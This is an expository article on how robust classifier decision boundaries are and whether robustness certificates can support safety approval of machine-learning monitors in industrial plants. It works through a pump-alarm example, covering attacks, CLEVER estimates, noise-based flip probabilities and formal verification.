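# Decision-boundary robustness of classifiers and its use in approving machine learning for industrial safety

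## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the two meanings of certification

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In an industrial plant, the input is usually a set of sensor readings, and the classes are equipment conditions, such as "normal" and "alarm". The classifier divides the space of possible readings into regions, each belonging to one class, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. An input close to that surface can change class after a small disturbance, such as electrical noise, a sensor that reads slightly low, or an attacker's deliberate alteration. Researchers who work on decision-boundary robustness study how far inputs lie from the boundary and which disturbances can move them across it.

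For some classifiers and some inputs, researchers can prove that no disturbance below a given size changes the predicted class. They call this proof a certificate. Regulators and safety assessors use the same word for a document that approves a product. Anyone who wants to use a classifier to monitor or control machinery needs to know how much of the case for approval such a proof can support.

### Scores, margins and the boundary

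Most classifiers compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) defines the decision region of a class as the set of inputs for which that class's score exceeds every other. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the two highest scores are equal.

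Take a pump monitor with two sensors, one for bearing temperature and one for vibration. The maker standardises both readings by subtracting the average in the training data and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose temperature averaged 60 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and vibration averaged 2.0 mm/s with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm/s. A bearing at 70 °C that vibrates at 3.5 mm/s then has standardised readings a = 2 and b = 3. The normal class has a constant score of 0 and the alarm class has the score

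f = 3a + 4b − 10,

so f is the margin between the two, and the monitor raises an alarm when f is positive. The decision boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 10. At (2, 3) the score is 6 + 12 − 10 = 8, and the alarm sounds.

The score of 8 means little by itself. Doubling both weights and the constant would raise the score at (2, 3) to 16 without changing any of the monitor's decisions. To find how much disturbance the alarm can withstand, one has to compare the margin with how fast the score changes as the readings change.

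### Distance to the boundary

That comparison depends on how we measure a change in the readings. The L2 distance is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest change in any single reading, so an L-infinity limit of 1 allows every sensor to err by up to 1 at the same time. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a closed formula for each distance when the score is linear. The L2 distance is the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights, and the L-infinity distance is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values.

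For the pump, the L2 norm of the weights is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the L2 distance is 8/5 = 1.6. The shortest path runs at right angles to the boundary and meets it at (1.04, 1.72). The sum of the weights is 7, so the L-infinity distance is 8/7, or about 1.14. If each reading can fall by at most ε, the score can fall by at most 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so it can first reach zero when ε = 8/7. In physical units, the alarm goes silent if the temperature sensor reads 5.7 °C low and the vibration sensor reads 0.57 mm/s low.

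The robustness radius is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier assigns to another class. *When to Trust AI* (2023) uses the term "maximal safe radius" for the same idea. A guarantee for the pump can cover only distances below its radius of 1.6, because at exactly 1.6 the score is 0 and the monitor does not raise an alarm.

Any claim of robustness also needs a perturbation set, the set of changed inputs that the claim covers. Researchers usually choose a ball, which contains all inputs within some radius r of the original input in a chosen norm. Radii in different norms are not interchangeable. With r = 1.2, every reading in the L2 ball around (2, 3) still raises the alarm, but the L-infinity ball of the same radius contains the point (0.8, 1.8), where the score is −0.4. The difference between the two balls grows with the number of sensors, because the corners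 of an L-infinity ball in d dimensions lie √d times the radius from its centre, or 10 times the radius for 100 sensors.

The choice of norm also reflects the kind of disturbance expected. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, note that L-infinity changes are small and affect every feature, while L1 changes, measured by the sum of the absolute changes, concentrate on a few features or even one. The L1 distance at (2, 3) is 8/4 = 2, which corresponds to a fault in the vibration sensor alone. A plant engineer who knows each instrument's tolerance may prefer a box with a separate limit for each sensor. The alarm at (2, 3) does not change for errors of up to εₐ in temperature and ε_b in vibration if 3εₐ + 4ε_b < 8. Limits of 1 and 1.2 meet this condition, but limits of 1 and 1.3 do not.

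With more than two classes, the competing class with the smallest margin does not always have the nearest boundary. Suppose the maker adds a class for a loose mounting, which shows up as strong vibration without heat, and gives it the score −5a + 10b − 21. At (2, 3) this score is −1, so the alarm score is 9 higher than the loose-mounting score and only 8 higher than the normal score. But the difference between the alarm and loose-mounting scores has weights 8 and −6, whose L2 norm is 10, so the boundary between those two classes is only 9/10 = 0.9 away. For linear scores, the robustness radius is the smallest ratio of margin to weight-difference norm over all competing classes.

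This arithmetic does not work directly for neural networks because their slope varies across inputs. Engineers have to search for the nearest boundary crossing or prove a lower limit on its distance.

### What moves a reading

The realistic perturbation set depends on the cause of the disturbance. An attacker who can alter the readings will look for the direction that lowers the score fastest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call such changes "intentionally worst-case". Lowering both pump readings by 1.15 silences the alarm, but raising the temperature reading by 1.15 and lowering the vibration reading by the same amount leaves a score of 6.85.

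A probability describes random noise better than a radius does, because the noise has no chosen direction and no ball, however large, contains all Gaussian noise. If independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 affects each reading, the score varies with a standard deviation of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Zero is 3.2 standard deviations below the score of 8, so noise prevents the alarm in about 7 of every 10,000 measurements.

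Sensor faults are neither malicious nor random in this sense, because they have structure and often persist. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) give formulas for ten of them on standardised channels, with a severity s between 0 and 1. A bias adds 3s to every reading, a linear drift adds an error that grows from zero to 3s over the time window, and a stuck sensor reports the constant 3s. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) instead model a stuck sensor as one that repeats its last valid reading. They also include timing faults, which they trace to late records and poor synchronisation in industrial data systems. The terminology is not settled either, as Windmann and colleagues use the label "Drift" for a constant offset, which Brandt and colleagues would call a bias.

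Windmann and colleagues cite aerospace literature in which these faults include constant biases of 1.2 to 60 percent of the nominal value and gain errors that reduce the sensor's reading to 0.3 to 0.7 of the true signal. The table shows some faults of this kind in the vibration sensor when the pump's true state at the moment of measurement is (2, 3).

| Fault in the vibration channel | Reported (a, b) | Score | Alarm |
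|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of −0.5 mm/s | (2, 2) | 4 | yes |
| Drift of −0.01 standardised units a day, after 250 days | (2, 0.5) | −2 | no |
| Gain error: the sensor reports 70 percent of the true vibration | (2, 0.9) | −0.4 | no |
| Delay of four minutes while b rises by 0.5 a minute | (2, 1) | 0 | no |
| Stuck at the training average | (2, 0) | −4 | no |

None of the reported values would look odd to an operator, and a stuck reading of 0 is the most ordinary value the sensor can give. Brandt and colleagues likewise note that corrupted measurements in real installations can stay within valid physical ranges. A stuck sensor's error is the distance between the frozen value and the true one. This error grows as the pump gets worse, so no robustness radius fixed in advance covers it. For example, if the true vibration reaches b = 6 while the reading stays at 0, the error is 6.

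Faults can also affect several channels at once. Brandt and colleagues disturb one channel at a time, which lets them trace the damage to that channel, but Windmann and colleagues describe a buoy on which low battery voltage affected every temperature channel simultaneously. Nuclear plants have a similar problem. *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024) lists the usual failures there as radiation-induced drift, noise coupled between channels through heat and electronics, and intermittent dropout, rather than the independent Gaussian noise that designers tend to assume.

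Lasting changes in the plant can cause errors even when the readings are accurate. Suppose a mechanic fits a new type of bearing that runs 5 °C hotter when healthy. A healthy pump that used to sit at (1, 1), with a score of −3, now sits at (2, 1), on the boundary, and a slight increase in vibration sets off a false alarm. The true line between healthy and failing pumps has moved, but the monitor still uses the boundary its maker drew for the old bearing. Windmann and colleagues leave such process-level shifts out of their benchmark when scoring them would require a detailed simulator to supply the correct answers.

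### Certificates and approvals

Research on evading classifiers began with spam filters. It became prominent after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013) reported that an imperceptible, non-random change to an image could alter a network's prediction. The paper named the altered images "adversarial examples". A year later Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness mainly to the linear nature of networks. The pump formula shows why linearity could be enough. With 100 inputs and an average weight of 3.5, moving every input by only 0.023 can reduce a score of 8 to zero. Many defences followed, and new attacks defeated them. In 2017 Hein and Andriushchenko published what they described as the first formal guarantees for individual inputs, which were lower limits on the size of any change that could alter the decision. Other certificates from the same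 year used automated logical solvers. The weakness persists, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

A certificate in this sense is a mathematical guarantee that the predicted class is constant over a perturbation set. Some certificates hold with certainty and others with a stated level of confidence. For the pump at (2, 3), a complete certificate is that the score can fall by at most 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 within an L2 distance of 1.5, so it stays positive. Hein and Andriushchenko stress that such a guarantee holds for changes "due to noise or sensor failure" as much as for attacks. This is useful in industry because the cause of a changed reading is irrelevant as long as the reading lies inside the set. However, the guarantee does not cover readings outside the set, and four of the five faults in the table fall outside the largest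 ball that anyone could certify at (2, 3).

A certificate also doesn't show whether the predicted class is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that it bounds the distance to the nearest input that the classifier assigns to a different class, and that this input may be the correctly classified one. At (1, 1) the pump monitor reports "normal" with an L2 radius of 0.6. If the pump is in fact failing at that point, the monitor misses the failure, and the certificate guarantees that it also reports "normal" for every input within that radius.

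Approval is a decision by a regulator, an assessor or an operator that a product may be used. In ISO's *conformity assessment* pages, certification means written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The European Union's aviation law defines it as recognition, "based on an appropriate assessment", of compliance with the applicable requirements. The law's rules allow authorities to limit, suspend or revoke a certificate. A theorem about a classifier cannot be revoked, but it applies to one set of weights and may not hold for the model after it is retrained.

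The two meanings of "certification" cause confusion. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) began their review of 217 papers with the third-party definition and concluded that no certification method in that sense yet existed for machine-learning software. For their literature search, however, they broadened "certification" to any process that aims at reliability and safety. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) still found a "significant gap" between academic results and the certification requirements of real applications. Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates may provide more "security theater" than security, because users who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other precautions.

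That charge seems too strong for plants in general, where an assessor can treat a proof as one piece of evidence among several. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried this in a joint project in 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, they applied formal methods to a neural network for ground maintenance that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. They found that the methods could help assess stability and robustness for some of EASA's certification objectives, but the tools still needed to scale to larger models.

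An operator deciding whether to rely on the pump monitor wants to know how often it will fail to raise an alarm while the pump is failing. The proof at (2, 3) concerns a single reading, whereas this rate covers all the readings the monitor will receive. If the alarm is a formal safety function, the rate must also fall within the band that its safety integrity level prescribes. To derive the rate from the proof, someone has to establish that sensor errors stay inside the certified set, that the installed software computes the same f, and that 3a + 4b = 10 is close to the line where pumps really begin to fail. Proof can help with the software, but the sensors and pumps require measurement at the plant.

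## Measuring how easily an input crosses the boundary

Dividing the score by its slope gives the exact distance to the pump monitor's straight boundary, but only a rough distance to a curved one. Suppose another maker's monitor uses, for readings above the average, the alarm score

q = ab − 2,

which rises fastest when heat and vibration increase together. At (2, 3) the score is 4. Its slope there is 3 per unit of temperature and 2 per unit of vibration, with an L2 norm of √13, or 3.61, so the division gives 4/3.61 = 1.11. The actual boundary is the curve ab = 2, whose nearest point, (0.76, 2.64), lies 1.29 away.

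### Searching for the nearest crossing

An input's robustness radius is its distance to the nearest input that the classifier assigns to another class. This radius can be large even when the classifier is wrong about the input. In *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) therefore set the radius of a misclassified input to zero.

An attack searches for a small change to the input that alters the predicted class. If it finds one of size 1.4, the radius is at most 1.4. If it finds nothing, the radius may still be small, because the search may have missed the closest part of the boundary. Attacks therefore give upper bounds on the radius, but a safety argument needs a lower bound.

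DeepFool, whose linear formulas gave the pump's distances, handles a curved boundary by applying them repeatedly. At each point, it computes the margin over every competing class and the slope of that margin, treats the margins as linear, and moves to the nearest of the resulting straight boundaries. It repeats this until the class changes. On the curved monitor, the first move leads from (2, 3) to (1.08, 2.38), where the score is 0.57. The second leads to (0.88, 2.30), where the score is 0.02, and the third ends almost exactly on the boundary at (0.87, 2.29). That point is 1.33 from the start, 3 percent farther than the nearest crossing. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* that DeepFool usually needs about three steps. It stops as soon as it reaches another class, so it isn't guaranteed to find the nearest crossing.

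Brau and colleagues compute the slope only once, at the original input. For each competing class, they follow a straight line in the direction in which the margin falls fastest at that input, and look for the shortest distance at which the margin is zero. A margin can cross zero several times along a line, so they first adjust the search interval to catch the earliest crossing. They then find the distance by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval whose two ends belong to different classes. The result is the smallest distance over all competing classes. On the curved monitor, the line crosses the boundary at a distance of 1.34.

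The line search is slightly less accurate than DeepFool here, but its simplicity lets Brau and colleagues bound its error. Close to a smooth boundary, following the slope from the input leads almost straight to the nearest crossing. Within a zone around the boundary, they can therefore turn the measured distance into a lower limit on the radius. They estimate the zone's width from experiments, though, so the limit may be wrong if the estimate is.

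Projected gradient descent starts from a chosen radius and searches the ball for a point that the classifier assigns to another class. Each step moves the point in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. If the point leaves the ball, the method projects it back to the nearest point inside. For an L-infinity ball, each step usually changes every reading by the same amount. For the original pump monitor, with a radius of 1.2 and steps of 0.5, the search moves from (2, 3) to (1.5, 2.5), where the score is 4.5, and then to (1, 2), where it is 1. The next step would reach (0.5, 1.5), which is outside the ball, so the point is projected back to (0.8, 1.8). The score there is −0.4 and the alarm is silent. With a radius of 1.1, the search ends at (0.9, 1.9) with a score of 0.3, and the alarm still sounds. Repeating the search at other radii brings the estimate closer to the exact distance to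 the boundary, which is 8/7, or about 1.14. On a neural network, the search can get stuck where every small step raises the margin, so testers usually restart it from several random points.

Two attacks on the same network can give very different upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises the size of the change together with a penalty for keeping the original class, succeeded at an average L2 distance of 0.195. An iterative gradient attack closely related to projected gradient descent needed 0.721. In the L-infinity norm, the gradient attack needed the smaller change, 0.018 compared with 0.023 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Running an attack for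 too few steps can also make a defence look stronger than it is. On networks with a defence called defensive distillation, 50 steps of the gradient attack were not enough to fool the network on every image, so Weng and colleagues raised the number to 250 or 500.

### Estimating a lower bound from sampled slopes

A limit on the margin's slope gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. If the margin at the input is g and its slope is at most L everywhere within distance R of the input, a change of size s within that distance can lower the margin by at most Ls. The class therefore cannot change within a distance of g/L, as long as g/L is no larger than R. L is called a Lipschitz constant of the margin in that region.

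For the curved monitor, the norm of the slope at (a, b) is √(a² + b²), so its largest value within R of (2, 3) is 3.61 + R. Choosing R = 1.5 gives L = 5.11 and a bound of 4/5.11 = 0.78. The maximum slope is lower in a smaller ball, and the best choice, R = 0.89, gives a bound of 0.89. The true radius, 1.29, lies between this proved lower bound and the 1.33 that DeepFool found.

For a network with many layers, nobody can read off the largest slope in this way. Weng and colleagues estimate it with a score called CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. They draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the input, compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each point and keep the largest. They repeat this 500 times and fit the 500 maxima with a reverse Weibull distribution, which describes maxima of quantities that have a finite upper limit. They use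 the upper limit of the fitted distribution as L. The score is the smaller of g/L and the ball's radius R, and with several competing classes it is the smallest such value. No sampled gradient norm can exceed the true maximum in the ball, so they rely on the fit to estimate any shortfall. If the fit underestimates it, L is too small and the score is too high.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, add a version that also uses how fast the slope itself changes. If the slope at the input has norm k and its rate of change is at most H, the margin after a change of size s is at least g − ks − Hs²/2. This stays non-negative up to

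s = (−k + √(k² + 2Hg)) / H.

On the curved monitor, H is exactly 1, and the formula gives −3.61 + √21 = 0.98, a better lower bound than 0.89. For networks, H is also estimated by sampling. In a test on a seven-layer network, the new score was the higher of the two for 82 percent of images when the competing class was the runner-up, but for only 24 percent when it was chosen at random.

Goodfellow (2018) raised the main objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. He pointed out that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a case in which the estimate fails completely. In this case, a staircase function in front of the classifier rounds every input to one of many closely spaced values. The decisions barely change, but the score is constant between steps, so its gradient there is zero.

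Digital sensors round their readings. Suppose the pump's converter rounds to the nearest 0.01. Every gradient CLEVER samples is then zero, so g/L has no finite value and the score rises to its cap of 5, while the true radius is still about 1.6. CLEVER formally applies only to functions without jumps, but Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp to meet that condition. If the ramps fill one ten-millionth of the ball, there is a 95 percent chance that all 512,000 samples miss them.

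Researchers call this gradient masking. The gradients give an attack no useful direction, even though the boundary is still nearby. Masking weakens gradient-based attacks and also inflates CLEVER scores. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for a way to measure it, because testers who suspect masking otherwise have to design a stronger attack for each network.

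In reply, Weng and colleagues pass the input through the rounding step but compute the gradient as if rounding changed nothing. For the pump, this restores the slope of 5 and the score of 1.6. They tested this on a 121-layer image classifier with 100 photographs. With the runner-up as the competing class, masking no longer raised the average score, which was 0.142 without rounding, 0.102 when they cut the colour depth from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

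The repair works if the tester knows which step hides the slope. Goodfellow had already granted that case and was more worried about silent failures, such as saturated units whose gradients the computer rounds to zero. The results in Weng and colleagues' original paper also support his point that an estimate is not a bound. For the image classifier Inception-v3, the CLEVER score was higher than the distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack on 25 percent of images when the target was the least likely class. The score was therefore not a valid lower bound for those images. For a digit classifier with bounded activation units, the average score was 3.31, although the attack succeeded at an average distance of 2.35. The same kind of network without bounded units had a score of 1.26 and an attack distance of 2.38. The score was more than twice as high with bounded units, although the attack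 was no harder. Bounded units are flat above their limit, which may explain the higher score.

### Noise and the shape of the boundary

Even an exact radius describes only the worst direction. In the original pump example, a worst-case shift of 1.6 silences the alarm. Independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each reading gives the score a standard deviation of 4 and silences the alarm only 2.3 percent of the time. For a straight boundary and this kind of noise, the distance to the boundary determines the probability of crossing it, so both measures rank inputs in the same order.

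That changes when the boundary bends. Suppose the maker decides that strong vibration in a cool bearing indicates a loose mounting, and lets the alarm sound only if 3a + 4b − 10 and 4a − 3b + 9 are both positive. At (2, 3) both expressions equal 8. The two boundary lines meet at a right angle and each lies 1.6 away, so the radius is still 1.6. But noise can now silence the alarm by pushing the reading across either line, which happens 1 − 0.97725² = 4.5 percent of the time. The probability would be 13.5 percent if the boundary were a circle of radius 1.6 around the reading, and 0.8 percent if the only silent region were a disc of radius 0.5 whose edge lies 1.6 away.

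The gap between random and worst-case changes grows with the number of sensors. In d dimensions, a unit step in a random direction moves the input only about 1/√d towards a flat boundary, because the rest of the step runs parallel to the boundary. A random step must therefore be about r√d long to reach a boundary at distance r. With 100 sensors and a radius r of 1.6, that length is about 16.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove a more general version in *Robustness of classifiers*. If an attacker can choose the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions, the change must be about √(d/m) times the radius. An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1 percent of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about 10 times as large as the worst case. For m = 250 and a straight boundary, the theorem puts the required size between 0.90 and 1.13 times this estimate. The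 bounds are much looser for a single random direction. With 100 sensors and two classes, the required change is between 3.1 and 330 times the radius, with a probability of at least 70 percent.

For a curved boundary the result needs a limit on the curvature. Fawzi and colleagues take a point on the boundary between two classes and find the largest ball that touches this point and fits entirely inside one class's region. They do the same on the other side and keep the smaller radius. The smallest such radius over the whole boundary is the reciprocal of the curvature κ, so a straight boundary has κ = 0 and a circle of radius 5 has κ = 0.2. If r is the distance to the boundary, their condition is

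κr ≤ 0.2m / (ζd),

where ζ depends on m and the chosen confidence. When the condition holds, curvature lowers the lower limit by at most 12.5 percent and raises the upper limit by at most 45 percent.

The condition is strict. For 25,000 inputs and m = 250, ζ is about 1.3, and every ball must have a radius at least 640 times r. For one random direction among 100 sensors, ζ is about 1,090, and the balls must be more than 500,000 times as large as r. Fawzi and colleagues could not calculate κ for real networks, so they drew two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked almost flat except where two of them met. They also compared the rule with measured distances on four image classifiers, using subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions. The average ratio of measured to predicted distance was between 1.00 and 1.10. Real classifiers therefore seem to follow the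 rule, although nobody has proved that they meet the condition. However, both distances in this test came from searches similar to DeepFool.

A plant does not gain the full factor of √d, because each sensor adds its own noise. If each of 100 readings has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, the total length of the noise is about 8, but its component towards a flat boundary still has a standard deviation of 0.8. With a radius of 1.6, the alarm still fails 2.3 percent of the time. The factor of √d is the advantage of an attacker who can apply a perturbation of the same total length in the worst direction.

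Giraudon and colleagues show that if a classifier is linear and each reading has an independent error drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, the probability of a flip is at most exp(−r²/2ε²), where r is the L2 radius. With 100 equally weighted sensors and a radius of 1.6, an attacker can silence the alarm by shifting every reading by 0.16, but independent errors of up to 0.52 silence it at most 1 percent of the time.

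### Misclassification probability under realistic noise

If engineers know how their sensors err, they can calculate the probability of a flip directly. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, give each input x its own error distribution pₓ and define

P = ∫ 1{class of x + e ≠ class of x} pₓ(e) de,

where the indicator 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In practice, they draw errors from pₓ, add them to the input and count how often the class changes. The classifier can be a black box. Like the radius, P measures changes in the prediction, so it counts as misclassification only if the original prediction was right.

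Since one fault can disturb several sensors, the distribution should include correlations between their errors. In the original pump monitor, both weights are positive, so errors of the same sign add up. With a standard deviation of 0.8 in each reading, a correlation of 0.5 raises the score's standard deviation from 4 to 4.87, and the alarm fails 5.0 percent of the time. With a correlation of −0.5, the errors partly cancel and the failure rate drops to 0.3 percent. Adding the loose-mounting rule removes this benefit, because its second expression is most sensitive to errors of opposite sign. At a correlation of −0.5, the monitor with this rule fails 5.3 percent of the time, about 19 times as often as the original, although both have a radius of 1.6.

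Scher and Trügler compared P with attack-based distance on three classifiers, drawing 10,000 errors per input for the first two. On the Iris flower data and the Ionosphere radar data, the two measures ranked some inputs differently. They agreed best at one noise level, which depended on the classifier and would not necessarily match the noise in a real application. Adding random correlations changed the results for Iris but hardly affected those for Ionosphere.

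Their third test is closer to industrial use. A small network used ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria would be below 10 km. The weather data came with ten alternative reconstructions for each time step, from which Scher and Trügler calculated how the errors of the ten variables varied together. For many time steps, these errors were practically certain not to change the prediction, and the probability of a change was never above 50%. The distance DeepFool computes could not have shown this, because it does not account for the size of the errors.

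The statistical error of a sampled rate depends on the rate and the number of draws, not on the number of sensors. With 10,000 draws and a true rate of 2.3 percent, the standard error is 0.15 percentage points for two sensors or two hundred. Scher and Trügler's conclusion that sampling works only with few inputs therefore seems too pessimistic for the calculation itself. The hard part with two hundred sensors is finding out how all their errors vary together.

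### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure how gradually a classifier passes from one class to another. They convert the scores to probabilities and let g be the probability of class i minus that of class j. For inputs u and v that the classifier assigns to i and j, they measure the part of the straight segment between them on which g lies between two limits α and β. The thickness is the average length of that part over many pairs:

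Θ = E[ ‖u − v‖ · ∫₀¹ 1{α < g(tu + (1 − t)v) < β} dt ].

They take u from the training data and use an attack on u to find v. If α = 0, β = 0.75 and a logistic function converts the pump classifier's score to a probability, the difference g reaches 0.75 when the alarm has a probability of 0.875. This happens at a score of ln 7, or about 1.95, so the boundary's thickness is 1.95/5 = 0.39.

Yang and colleagues trained several types of network on CIFAR-10 and found that the boundary was thinnest without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), thicker with it, and thickest with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Accuracy on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and sensor noise, rose in the same order. Among networks trained on attacked images, thickness distinguished more robust models from less robust ones, while the average distance to the boundary did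 not. This comparison is less conclusive because the researchers could only approximate that distance with an attack.

Thickness also depends on the scale of the classifier's scores, not just the position of the boundary. If the pump's maker doubles both weights and the constant, the thickness halves to 0.19, but the monitor makes the same decisions. Weight decay keeps weights small, so some of the measured difference between training methods may reflect the scale of the scores. Yang and colleagues also point out that a classifier that switches back and forth between two classes along a segment can have the same thickness as one that switches once. They use attack directions to reduce this problem, since an attack tends to stop at the nearest switch.

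The average radius over a test set depends heavily on which inputs the tester picked, because inputs near the middle of a class region have large radii under any classifier. Giraudon and colleagues therefore propose dividing each radius by a quantity that is calculated from the classifier's loss and is small for difficult inputs. For the pump monitor this quantity equals the score, so the result is 1.6/8 = 0.2 at (2, 3) and at every other correctly classified reading. This result also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling the weights would again halve it.

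### A noise level taken from the data

A tester who does not know the sensors' errors still has to choose how much noise to apply. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, derive the amount from the data. Several of them work at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, and they want to estimate failure probabilities for risk assessments of machinery. They find the two data points of different classes that lie closest together and take half their distance as the noise limit ε. Balls of this radius around points of different classes do not overlap, so a classifier could in principle be right on every noisy input. They then add random noise, spread evenly up to ε, to the test inputs and calculate

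MSCR = (accuracy with noise − accuracy without noise) / accuracy without noise.

A minimal separation corruption robustness (MSCR) of −5 percent means that noise reduces the classifier's accuracy by 5 percent, a loss that a better boundary could have avoided.

Siedel and colleagues trained classifiers with increasing amounts of noise to see whether the measure would rise. On a two-dimensional data set with 4,674 points, ε was only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The MSCR of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, rose from −0.13 percent without training noise to 0.09 percent with the most. On CIFAR-10, ε was 0.106, or 27 of 255 brightness levels in every pixel, and the effect was much larger:

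| Training noise | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise up to ε | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.7% | 59.3% | −35.4% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% | −0.4% |
| 0.106 (= ε) | 86.1% | 88.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% | 2.7% |

The last row shows that MSCR alone is not enough to rank classifiers. The network trained with the most noise has the highest MSCR, but it classifies fewer images correctly than the network trained with noise of 0.07, on both clean and noisy images. Its MSCR is positive because noise happens to correct some of its errors.

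Moderate training noise did not always reduce accuracy. On the two-dimensional data, it more than halved the random forest's error on clean inputs, from 0.47 to 0.22 percent. The gain on CIFAR-10 was too small to be statistically significant after 20 runs.

The class separation had little practical meaning. Siedel and colleagues saw no sudden drop in accuracy at ε, and the best amount of training noise was almost twice ε on one data set and less than a fifth of it on the other. They recommend testing with the actual disturbances where these are known. The limit also depends on a single pair of points, so one mislabelled pump record next to a correctly labelled one could reduce it almost to zero.

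### Two boundaries at the same distance

The table shows each measure at (2, 3) for the original pump monitor and for the version with the loose-mounting rule. For CLEVER and thickness, the second monitor's score is the smaller of its two expressions. For MSCR, we assume the closest healthy and failing pumps in the data are 4 apart in L2 distance, so the noise extends to a distance of 2.

| Measure | Straight boundary | Corner | What the number establishes |
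|---|---|---|---|
| Distance found by an attack | 1.6 | 1.6 | Upper bound on the radius |
| CLEVER | 1.6 | 1.6 | Estimate of a lower bound |
| Curvature | 0 | infinite | Whether the √(d/m) theorem applies |
| Thickness | 0.39 | 0.39 | Comparison between models |
| Flip probability, independent noise of 0.8 | 2.3% | 4.5% | Failure rate at this reading, if the noise model is right |
| Flip probability, correlation of −0.5 | 0.3% | 5.3% | The same |
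| MSCR | −5.2% | −10.4% | Average loss under artificial noise |

Attack distance, CLEVER and thickness give the same values for both monitors, because the path to a nearest crossing and the steepest slope are the same in both. Curvature separates them but exaggerates the difference. Rounding the corner with a circle of radius 0.01 would reduce the curvature from infinity to 100 and leave the flip probability almost unchanged. If the maker gave loose mountings their own class, Fawzi and colleagues would assess each pair of classes separately and find a curvature of zero, although noise would still silence the alarm twice as often.

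Few of these numbers are guarantees. An attack distance is guaranteed only as an upper bound on the input's distance to the boundary. The ratio of margin to slope is a guaranteed lower bound if the slope used is proven to be the largest in the ball around the input. CLEVER estimates that slope by sampling, so its result is not a guaranteed bound. Thickness and MSCR provide no guarantee for any single input.

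A sampled flip probability can support a statistical guarantee if the noise model is right. If 10,000 random errors produce no flip, the tester can state with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below 0.03 percent. Showing that the probability is below one in a million takes about three million random errors without a flip. Each result holds only for one reading of one pump.

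## Proving that a whole region stays on one side of the boundary

Even if ten thousand random errors don't flip the decision, another error of the same size might still silence the alarm. To rule that out, a program called a verifier has to cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the perturbation set. It takes a trained classifier and a property, such as "the alarm score is positive for every reading within 0.7 of this one", and proves the property, refutes it with a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

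A sound verifier never declares a false property proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves every true property. Neither quality is enough alone, because a program that never proves anything is sound and a program that always answers "proved" is complete. Anyone who treats an attack's failure to find a counterexample as a proof is using the attack as an unsound verifier. A safety argument needs soundness most, because a sound but incomplete verifier only fails to prove some true properties.

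### Why exact verification is hard

Most work on verification concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get z, and outputs max(0, z). A unit is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. If we know the state of every unit, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can quickly find the lowest margin. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

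No known method always avoids this growth. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input in a given region is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and that a fast method for this problem would yield fast methods for thousands of others for which none is known. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave a proof of NP-completeness that had gaps, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired them.

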